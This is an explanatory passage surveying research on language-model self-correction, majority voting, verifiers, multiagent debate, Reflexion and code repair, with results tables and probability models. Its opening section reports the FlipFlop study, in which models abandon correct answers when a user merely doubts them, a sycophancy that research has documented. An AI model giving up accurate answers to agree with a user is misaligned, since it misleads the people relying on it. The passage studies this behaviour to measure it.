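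### What happens when someone asks "Are you sure?"

Part of the damage may come from the challenge itself. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Are You Sure?* with the FlipFlop experiment. A model answers a question with a fixed set of possible answers. A simulated user then questions the answer without giving any argument against it, and the model either confirms or changes it.

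Across ten models, seven tasks and more than 67,000 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers when challenged, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8 points. Replying "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23 points, as did claiming that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong.

A model can have some ability to detect its own mistakes and still do worse by acting on it. All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But 88.4% of its first answers were right on average, so to break even it had to correct wrong answers at about 7.6 times the rate at which it changed right ones. The actual ratio was at most 2.9, since a changed wrong answer may still be wrong. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

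FlipFlop tests more than self-critique, because a user who says "I don't think so" has offered an opinion. Laban and colleagues attribute the effect to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. But when a scaffold sends "Are you sure?" automatically, the model receives the same words it would from a doubtful user. All ten models date from 2023 or earlier, and the size of the effect may well have changed since, particularly as training can reduce it.

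### A small test with images

*The self-critique paradox* (2025), a blog post by Armin Parchami published by Snorkel AI, which sells training data, describes a test of two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Each model attempted 50 visual reasoning tasks, with five rounds of critique and improvement. Accuracy fell by 10% overall. On tasks where the first score was at least 75%, Sonnet fell from 98.1% to 56.9% and o4-mini from 94.2% to 78.4%. On tasks where the first score was below 35%, Sonnet rose from 0% to 60% and o4-mini from 0% to 20%.

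Parchami's explanation is that the critic invents faults in good answers and finds real ones in bad answers. He recommends no critique for easy tasks and three to five rounds for hard ones. The claim about invented faults is consistent with Huang and colleagues' findings, but his experiment is too small and too simple to support the advice. The 60% figure represents three tasks that improved, and the 20% figure represents one.

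Sorting the tasks by their first score also skewed his comparison, because a score near 100% has little room to rise and a score of 0% cannot fall. Suppose the models could not tell right answers from wrong ones, and after five rounds 40% of the right answers had become wrong and 40% of the wrong ones had become right. The easy group would drop from 98.1% to 59.6% and the hard group would climb from 0% to 40%, much like Sonnet's result. To show that the critique did more than this on the hard tasks, Snorkel would have needed a comparison in which the models simply answered again. The advice also assumes that someone can identify the hard tasks before knowing which answers are wrong.

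### Newer models and answers that are easy to check

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five newer models. They chose tasks where they thought revision might help, so their results show where it can help but not how often it does.

In the first task, the model must make every condition true in each of 234 logic formulas like the earlier one with A, B and C. One example has 19 variables and 40 conditions. The other tests in the table come from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level academic questions. Each cell gives the percentage of right answers before and after revision.

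| Model | Logic formulas | BIG-Bench Extra Hard, short answers | BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
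| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Most scores rose, and the logic formulas showed by far the largest gains. On average, revision removed about two thirds of the errors there. The gains for Gemini Pro, the strongest of the five, were small. Stav and colleagues suggest that it had less room to improve and may already correct itself while it reasons. (They used Gemini 3 Pro for the first three columns and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the last, because Google withdrew a preview version partway through.)

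The effect of revision on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers depended greatly on the task. On the logic formulas, the model initially got 177 of 234 answers right. Revision repaired 42 of the 57 wrong answers (74%) and spoiled none of the right ones.

Stav and colleagues report that, on the 400 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, revision repaired 12.75% of Haiku's answers and spoiled 13.25%. Those are shares of all the questions. Haiku started with 140 right answers and 260 wrong ones, so it spoiled 38% of the right answers (53) and repaired 20% of the wrong ones (51). Because its starting accuracy was 35%, it would have broken even with a repair rate only 0.54 times the spoil rate. The actual ratio was 0.52, and Haiku ended with two fewer right answers.

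A model can check its answer to a logic formula one condition at a time, and the models seem to have done this well, since none spoiled its answers to more than 2.1% of all the formulas. But the prompts may also explain part of the gains. The review prompt for the formulas includes an instruction to check every condition step by step, and the first prompt does not. A single call with that instruction might have produced some of the same improvement, as the better first prompt did for Huang and colleagues.

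On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt calls for an answer in a fixed short form, while the revision prompt explicitly allows the model to think step by step. Some of the gain may therefore come from the longer chain of thought rather than from criticism. Humanity's Last Exam gives a cleaner comparison because both prompts call for step-by-step reasoning. All five models gained between 1 and 7 points there, but the gain was statistically significant for only two.

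Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard on how easy it is to check and how much reasoning it requires. The average gain from revision was larger on tasks that were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on tasks that needed more reasoning (0.54). Revision raised scores by 16 points on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, and lowered them by 4 on film recommendations. The correlation with ease of checking supports their main claim, but the correlation with reasoning is harder to interpret because permission to write out steps should also help most on tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

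They also tested three word games. In Codenames, one player gives a single-word clue that should lead a partner to three target words and away from three decoys. Several clues may be reasonable, with no single correct one. Haiku replaced its first clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also changed its clue often, in 85% of turns, but its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29.

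Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with repeated sampling, an omission that matters most for the logic formulas. Haiku solved 75.6% of them at the first attempt. If every new attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of two attempts would be right for 94% of the formulas, about the same as the 93.6% Haiku solved with one draft and one revision. A few lines of code could pick out the right answer, although that would count as outside help. The true figure for two attempts would probably be lower than 94%, because a model that fails on a formula once is more likely to fail on it again.

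## Does drawing several answers work better than revising one?

Drawing several answers usually works better than revising one when the question has a short answer. Huang and colleagues published GSM8K results that allow a rough comparison at three model calls. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell slightly when it wrote a draft, a critique and a rewrite. With a majority vote over three separate answers, a slightly older version of the model improved from 76.7% to 82.5%. Voting helps less when a model keeps making the same mistake, and it doesn't work for an essay or a long program.

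### Voting on the answer

The usual voting method is *self-consistency*, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The scaffold sends the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, so that the model writes a different chain of thought each time. A program then extracts the final answer from each reply, ignoring the reasoning, and returns the most common one.

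In one of their examples, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The problem is to find how far he travels between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B always picked the most likely token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains of thought reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Voting relies on different lines of reasoning reaching the same right answer while wrong answers vary.

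With 40 samples per question, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. On CommonSenseQA it rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, which brought most of the gain. They also tried giving more weight to replies with a higher probability under the model, but this did no better (74.1% on GSM8K) than a plain vote, because the model assigned its replies similar probabilities.

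The arithmetic is simplest for a question with two possible answers. If each of nine independent samples is right with probability p, the majority is right when at least five of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ⁱ, for i from 5 to 9

Here C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose which i samples are right. At p = 0.6 the result is 73%, and at p = 0.4 it is 27%. With 99 samples, the figures would be about 98% and 2%. Voting therefore makes the more likely answer even more likely to win, whether or not it is right.

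When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority. If 40% of samples are right and the rest split evenly among four wrong answers, the right answer will almost always win a large vote. But if 45% of samples agree on one wrong answer, that answer will win instead, and drawing more samples makes this more certain.

### Repeated mistakes

Samples from one model are drawn independently, but they share the same parameters and prompt, so anything in a question that misleads the model is present for every sample. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of a test's questions and a 30% chance on the other half. Its average accuracy is 60%, as in the first calculation. A majority vote of nine samples is right 99.9% of the time on the easy half and 9.9% of the time on the hard half, which averages to 55%. Voting therefore lowers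 this model's accuracy by five points, whereas it would have raised accuracy by thirteen points if the model had a 60% chance on every question.

With more votes, the accuracy would get closer to 50%, the share of questions that a single sample gets right more often than not. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. It also shows that voting converges on the right answer if shared influences never push the chance of a right answer below one half.

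Researchers often describe the problem with an effective number of votes. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two samples, then n samples are worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which describes an entry in a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand samples are worth only about ten. The formula measures how much the result of the vote varies, so a high effective number doesn't guarantee a right answer.

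Making the samples more different didn't help in the competition entry. The researchers assigned the samples different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, because they expected this to make the errors less correlated and improve the vote.

Voting has even less room to help newer models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results from five samples per question on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89 to 95% of questions, and when they were wrong, they were usually wrong all five times. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 answers and spoiled none, a gain of 1.7 percentage points. A small 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained more, with 98 answers corrected but 58 spoiled. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) also reports that gains levelled off early on modern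 models, with some declines when many samples were drawn.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) investigated whether reasoning makes mistakes more alike. Qwen3, an open model, can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, using the same parameters. Althoubi drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems in both modes and at two model sizes. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 30% to 49%.

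This should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the number of problems that the model usually got wrong. The share of problems with fewer than half the samples right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors, both for models that reasoned at length and for models that did not. The reasoning models had fewer errors to remove, so the same eightfold increase in calls gained them only 1.1 percentage points, against 3.5 for the others.

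Different models also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also gave weaker models the same weight as the best one, which probably accounts for some of the gap. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which uses votes from 28 models on four tasks, shows how shared errors can leave some risk of a wrong verdict no matter how large the committee is.

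### Choosing with a verifier

A vote will almost never select a right answer that appears in only one sample out of a hundred, but a verifier can. If each sample is right with probability p, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 0.2 and k = 10, this gives 89%, as in the product description example. At p = 0.01 and k = 100, it gives 63%. The share of problems in a test set with at least one correct sample is called *coverage*, and it equals the accuracy you would get if a perfect verifier picked from the samples.

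In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage grows with the number of samples, using up to 10,000 per problem. In SWE-bench Lite, a model has to resolve real bug reports and requests from software projects by editing the code. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems, and MATH contains mathematics problems that are generally harder than those in GSM8K.

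| Model and test | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |

The best system at the time resolved 43% of the SWE-bench Lite issues in one attempt. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts with DeepSeek's model resolved 29.6% of the issues for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o resolved 24.0% for $39.

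The 56% on SWE-bench Lite assumes that the programmer already has the tests used to mark the attempts, because those same tests picked out the successful one. On MATH, an answer counts as right if the final result matches, so a very small model like Pythia-160M probably got many right by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought from Llama-3-8B, a larger model, that ended in right answers to GSM8K problems. More than 90% were valid, which makes luck a less likely explanation for that model.

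Coverage often kept rising steadily with each tenfold increase in samples. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why this is surprising. On a single problem where each sample succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k samples fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. This shrinks exponentially, so the gains should soon run out. But problems in a test set vary widely in difficulty. If some have success rates of 10%, others 1%, and others 0.1%, each tenfold increase makes the model likely to solve the next group. With enough very hard problems in the set, the average failure rate follows a power law, which falls much more slowly than an exponential.

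For the same reason, a formula that uses one average p can greatly overestimate coverage. If p is 0.4 on half the problems and zero on the other half, the average is again 0.2, but ten samples give coverage of just under 50% instead of 89%.

Without a reliable verifier, correct answers among the samples often go unselected. Llama-3-8B's coverage on MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to select the correct answers by majority vote and with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy with these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

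### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones, and the scaffold returns the first answer that passes. Each sample has a probability p of being right and passing, and a probability 0.1(1 − p) of being wrong and passing. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability

p / (p + 0.1(1 − p))

An answer that passes the verifier has a 71% chance of being right at p = 0.2 and a 9% chance at p = 0.01. The formula doesn't include the number of samples because drawing more makes it more likely that something passes, but not that what passes is right. At p = 0.2, ten samples give an overall accuracy of 69%, and no number of samples can take it above 71%. A better model raises this limit, to 99% at p = 0.9 with the same verifier.

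Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They accepted programs that passed the original HumanEval tests, then checked them with a much larger set of tests. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests used only whole numbers, so the fault didn't show.

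Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. This limits how much sampling can make up for a weak model. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model can't match its accuracy, even with unlimited samples.

The risk also grows with each attempt, because a task the model has already failed several times is probably hard. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this using values they had measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a right answer, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The verifier accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. Their formulas give the following results for the first three attempts.

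| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard if earlier attempts failed the tests | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the third attempt makes things worse on average, even ignoring the computation it uses. Stroebl and colleagues found in experiments with real samples that when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. The best number varied with the model and the harm an error did, and they tested only short programming tasks with human-written tests. But the ceiling applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

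### Debate between copies

Debate combines sampling with revision. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of ChatGPT answer the same question separately. They then gave each copy the others' answers and asked it to update its own. They could repeat this step for several rounds, and the copies usually ended up agreeing.

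In one example, a chest contains 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 gems and the other gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the second solution, the first copy corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds, and answered 560. In the next round it also answered 595. A vote between the original two answers would have tied.

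Du and colleagues also found cases in which every copy was wrong at first but the debate still reached the right answer, which a majority vote cannot do. With three copies and two rounds of debate, accuracy on GSM8K was 85%, compared with 77% for one copy and 81% for a majority vote. On arithmetic expressions with six numbers, debate scored 81.8% and voting scored 69.0%.

However, debate had used more responses than the vote, which had used only three. Huang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with GPT-3.5 and gave both methods the same number of responses. They used the full set of 1,319 problems, while Du and colleagues had used 100.

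| Responses | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

The second round of debate used three more responses without improving accuracy, while adding three more votes raised accuracy by almost three points. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate works mainly as another way of finding agreement among samples. They did not repeat the arithmetic test, where debate had its largest advantage.

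Even equal numbers of responses flatter debate, since each copy also has to read what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate samples would use as many tokens as a debate. For K copies and T rounds, counting the first answers as a round, the number is

k = KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r

where r is the reply's share of the tokens in one sample. This assumes that each copy reads only the others' latest replies. If the prompt and the reply are equally long, r is 0.5, and a debate with nine responses uses as many tokens as fifteen separate samples.

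Debate between copies of a model can produce less accurate answers than a vote taken beforehand. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined results from a 2025 experiment by Choi and colleagues in which five copies debated. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A vote on the five copies' first answers scored 74.7%, and the debate that followed scored 71.5%. In a simple model of debate with constant repair and spoil rates, the break-even condition is the same as for self-critique.

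One reason may be that copies conform to each other. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate to isolated revision, in which each copy revises its own answer alone. On a harder version of GSM8K, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 58.6% with debate and 63.0% with isolated revision, and debate used 3.1 times as many tokens. The larger model also conformed more than a 7-billion-parameter version did. This was a preliminary test with three runs of 100 problems.

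Most of the later comparisons also favour voting, or find no difference:

- *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. Voting scored 79.5% and debate in the style of Du and colleagues scored 63.9%. Another debate method, ChatEval, scored 81.1%, but it did worse than voting on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects.
- *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) covers 23 small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, but the advantage disappeared against a vote of nine samples.
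- *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate over voting, with many wins and losses that cancelled out.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine published studies covers debate and other systems of communicating agents. On average, these systems were 4.2 points less accurate than baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget.

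Debate might help more between different models than between copies of the same one. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) tested mixed teams in which some members had been trained for debate. The best team averaged 56.9%, compared with 52.4% for a mixed team without that training. But the best team contained only versions of Qwen3-4B, while two of the other team's five members were the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, so the training may not explain the whole difference. More encouragingly, a team that combined the two base models, both trained for debate, gained 5.0 points from debating.

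Debate should be most likely to help when each participant has information that the others lack. If they all receive the same prompt, their discussion adds no facts about the answer, just as a self-critique adds none. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an open model on a task that divides the evidence among the participants, but the debate still scored below random guessing among the four options. The participants also have to pass on the relevant evidence and use it correctly, which this model evidently could not do reliably.

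### Long answers and partial mistakes

Sampling works best when a program can compare the answers or check them with little compute. Numbers and multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, while a proof in Lean or a program with good tests is easy to check. The samples do not depend on each other, so a scaffold can run them at the same time, whereas a revision loop must finish each draft before improving it. A product can draw several samples and show the user only one reply. The user then waits little longer than for one answer, although all the samples still cost money.

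A plain vote doesn't work for essays, plans and most programs, just as it doesn't for the product descriptions. Wang and colleagues suggest that voting could be extended to open text if there were a good way to measure whether two answers agree.

Long answers are a problem for sampling, even with a perfect verifier. Suppose a report has 50 parts, and the model gets each part right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole report is right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of ten fresh reports is entirely right is only about 5%. Sampling discards each rejected report whole, although most of its parts were right.

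Now suppose that a check identifies the faulty parts, and the model rewrites only those, with the same 90% chance of getting each one right. After one round of revision, each part is right with probability 0.99, and the whole report with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. After two rounds, the whole report is right with probability 95%. Revision is far better here, but only because the check flags every faulty part and no good ones.

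## How much does feedback from tests and tools help?

Reliable feedback from outside the model can help a great deal if the model can act on it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models for texts with an exact number of words. GPT-5.6 Sol got 5% of its first drafts right. With a program reporting every error, it reached 99.6% within eight revisions. Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, reached 1.5% with the same kind of reports. Earlier experiments had found smaller gains, many of which came from feedback showing when to stop revising rather than what to change.

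### What a check adds

Some outside feedback, such as a search result, can contain facts the model never learned. Other feedback, such as a word count, could in principle be worked out from the draft, but the model may miscount, so it helps to have a program do the counting. Similarly, running code shows what it does, so the model doesn't have to predict it.

A reliable check stops the loop at a right answer, so the spoil rate is zero. It may also show the model what to fix. Suppose that on some task the first attempt is right with probability p, and that each revision repairs a wrong answer with probability r. With a checker that makes no mistakes, the chance of success within k revisions is

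1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)ᵏ

The scaffold could instead use the checker on k + 1 fresh attempts and give the model no feedback, which succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ⁺¹. Revision does better only if r is larger than p. If p is 0.2 and r is 0.4, one draft and three revisions succeed 83% of the time, against 59% for four fresh attempts. If r is only 0.1, revision succeeds 42% of the time, which is worse than making fresh attempts without feedback. If each revision takes two calls, one to explain the fault and one to rewrite, it has to succeed more often than two fresh attempts, which at p = 0.2 requires an r above 0.36. A comparison between a loop and a single answer is therefore weak evidence of how much the feedback helps, since the loop also has more attempts and a way to recognise a good one.

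### Reflexion

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built a loop that turns a bare verdict into a written lesson. It works as follows:

1. A language model, the actor, attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. Depending on the task, this is a fixed rule, a comparison with the correct answer, a set of tests or another call to a model.
3. If the attempt failed, a model reads the record of it together with the verdict, and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do next time.
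4. The scaffold stores the reflection in a memory that holds only the last one to three, and the actor starts again with that memory in its prompt.

Anything the agent learns is in those few paragraphs, and a false lesson can end up there as well as a true one.

The best-known result comes from ALFWorld, a set of simulated households in which the model reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. The simulator reports only whether the task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues wrote a simple rule that marked an attempt as failed if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. The Reflexion agent, which wrote reflections after failed attempts, solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. The comparison agent could also retry after a failure, but without reflections, and it stopped improving after six or seven trials. Reflexion's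 advantage was 22 percentage points.

One of the tasks was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On the first trial, the agent searched the drawers, picked up a mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, and then failed to switch on a lamp at desk 2. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second trial, it went straight there and succeeded. The room had not changed, so the agent could use a fact about it that it had lacked at the start. The agent did use outside feedback, but this is easier than learning a lesson that would help in a different room.

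For questions from HotpotQA and for programming, the verdict came from other sources.

| Test | Source of the verdict | Comparison | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-4 searching Wikipedia | The correct answer | 39% | 51% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4 given the relevant text | The correct answer | 68% | 80% |
| HumanEval, Python | Tests the model wrote | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | Tests the model wrote | 60.0% | 68.0% |
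| MBPP, Python | Tests the model wrote | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | Tests the model wrote | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| 40 hard LeetCode problems, Python | Tests the model wrote | 7.5% | 15.0% |

On HotpotQA, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and let the agent retry only the questions it had got wrong. Huang and colleagues later removed this help from their own loop, and the loop then lowered GPT-4's accuracy on HotpotQA instead of raising it. A user who already has the correct answer doesn't need the loop, so the rise from 39% to 51% does not predict what a user would get. The experiment still provides some evidence about the reflections, because the comparison runs could also retry but never solved a question they had failed at first. Putting the latest failed attempt into the prompt helped, and adding a written reflection raised accuracy by another 8 points, though the test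 had only 100 questions.

The programming runs did not use correct answers. Instead, GPT-4 wrote up to six tests for each problem, and the scaffold ran the program on them. The model also supplied the expected results, so it could misunderstand the problem in the same way when writing the program and the tests. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, compared with 16.3% on MBPP, another collection of short programming tasks. The loop stopped at those wrong programs and submitted them, and its MBPP score fell below that of a single attempt. The tests also rejected correct programs. Of the Python solutions to MBPP that failed the tests, 59% were correct.

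Shinn and colleagues tested the effects of reflection and tests separately on the 50 Rust problems. A single attempt solved 60%. Reflection without tests solved 52%, because the model could not tell when a program was already correct and broke it with further changes. Tests without reflection solved 60%, and both together solved 68%. These results fit the idea that critique is useful only if a check keeps the model from changing right answers, but each 8-point difference is only four problems, so they are weak evidence for how much each part contributes.

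Reflexion did not improve the HumanEval score of StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, which was 26% with or without it. It also helped little in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Shinn and colleagues stopped that experiment after four trials because the agent was not improving and its reflections were not useful.

### Andrew Ng's comparison

In his March 2024 letter *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*, Andrew Ng reported that GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of HumanEval in a single pass and GPT-4 solved 67.0%, while GPT-3.5 "wrapped in an agent loop" reached up to 95.1%. He concluded that the loop mattered far more than the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. These figures did much to popularise loops.

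Ng's team had collected these results from several research groups, and "up to" means that 95.1% was the best of them. In the text of the letter, Ng does not name the loop that achieved it or say whether that loop ran the code. Of the loops described so far, Reflexion ran the model's code, while Self-Refine only had the model read it. A week later, in *Agentic Design Patterns Part 2, Reflection*, Ng suggested going beyond self-criticism by running unit tests or searching the web, but he gave no scores for either.

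The single-pass starting scores are uncertain too. Ng gave 67.0% for GPT-4 in a single pass, whereas Shinn and colleagues gave 80.1% for GPT-4 on the same test. That 13-point gap is larger than the 11 points that Reflexion added. Ng's comparison is good evidence that a loop around a weak model could beat a single answer from a strong one on short, testable programs. But because it compared one attempt with many, it can't show how much of the gain came from feedback.

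### Critiques that use tools

In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model critiques its answer using the output of a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. If the answer passes the critique, the loop ends. Otherwise, the model revises it and checks again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The method needs no training because the prompt includes worked examples of tool use.

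A model that checks its draft with a search engine still has to choose what to search for, read the results, judge whether they contradict the draft and decide when to stop. The search gives it better evidence, but it can still judge wrongly, so it is more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than if a program simply accepted or rejected the answer.

### Code repair at equal cost

A failed test shows that a program is wrong and helps explain why, through an error message or an example of wrong output. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, tested whether repairing a failed program is better than writing a new one. They ran each program on the task's full set of tests. If it failed, the model received the program and the error message, explained the fault and wrote a repaired version. For a fair comparison, they also had the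 model write as many programs from scratch as the repair method produced in total, and used the same tests to identify correct ones.

Olausson and colleagues found that the benefit of repairing failed programs, compared with writing new ones, depended on the balance between first attempts and repairs. They tested GPT-4 on APPS, a collection of problems from programming interviews and competitions. When it wrote 10 programs and repaired each failure once, for up to 20 programs in all, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote 2 programs and made 10 repairs of each failure, for up to 22 in all, its success rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a varied set of first programs is more likely to include one that is nearly right, and that repeated repairs seldom help when the first program is far from correct.

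GPT-4's best result on APPS was about 8% above fresh sampling, and GPT-3.5 gained only marginally. These gains are relative, so an 8% gain would raise a success rate of 50% to 54%. The gains were small because repair helps only when the repair rate, r, is higher than the likelihood that a fresh attempt succeeds, p. Easier tasks have a higher repair rate, but a fresh attempt is also more likely to succeed on them. Olausson and colleagues found that the two rates rose and fell together, and they could not predict which would be higher on a given set of problems.

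The main comparison counted programs but not the text of the explanations, and leaving out the explanations favours repair. Counting every token instead gave the same overall pattern.

The tests showed that a program was wrong, but the model had to work out why. To measure how much this limited repair, Olausson and colleagues asked 16 programmers to explain the faults in 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time when based on its own explanations and 52.6% of the time when based on the programmers' explanations. On competition problems, the rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. The programmers sometimes said they were unsure, but GPT-4's explanations never expressed uncertainty.

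So although the tests showed clearly whether a program worked, part of the feedback was still self-critique, which was poor. Better explanations helped a lot, but nearly half of the repairs failed even with them. The models in this experiment date from 2023, and newer ones may well diagnose their own programs better.

### Detailed feedback against a bare retry

A checker that can state the exact error removes the need for the model to diagnose it. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, gave GPT-4 such a checker on four kinds of problem, with 100 examples of each:

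- In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match.
- In Blocksworld, it plans a sequence of moves that rearranges blocks into a given pattern.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with the ordinary words disguised.

The experiments varied the feedback the model received after a wrong answer. In some runs it learned only that the answer was wrong, while in others it also saw the first error or a list of all errors. In all of these runs, the prompt contained every earlier attempt, and the loop ended after at most 15 rounds. In the retry runs, the scaffold resent the original prompt, with no history, until the checker accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

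| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 as its own checker | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | 15 retries | 25 retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Replacing GPT-4's own verdict with a correct one made a large difference in every case. When GPT-4 checked its own work, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so it kept discarding correct answers until time ran out.

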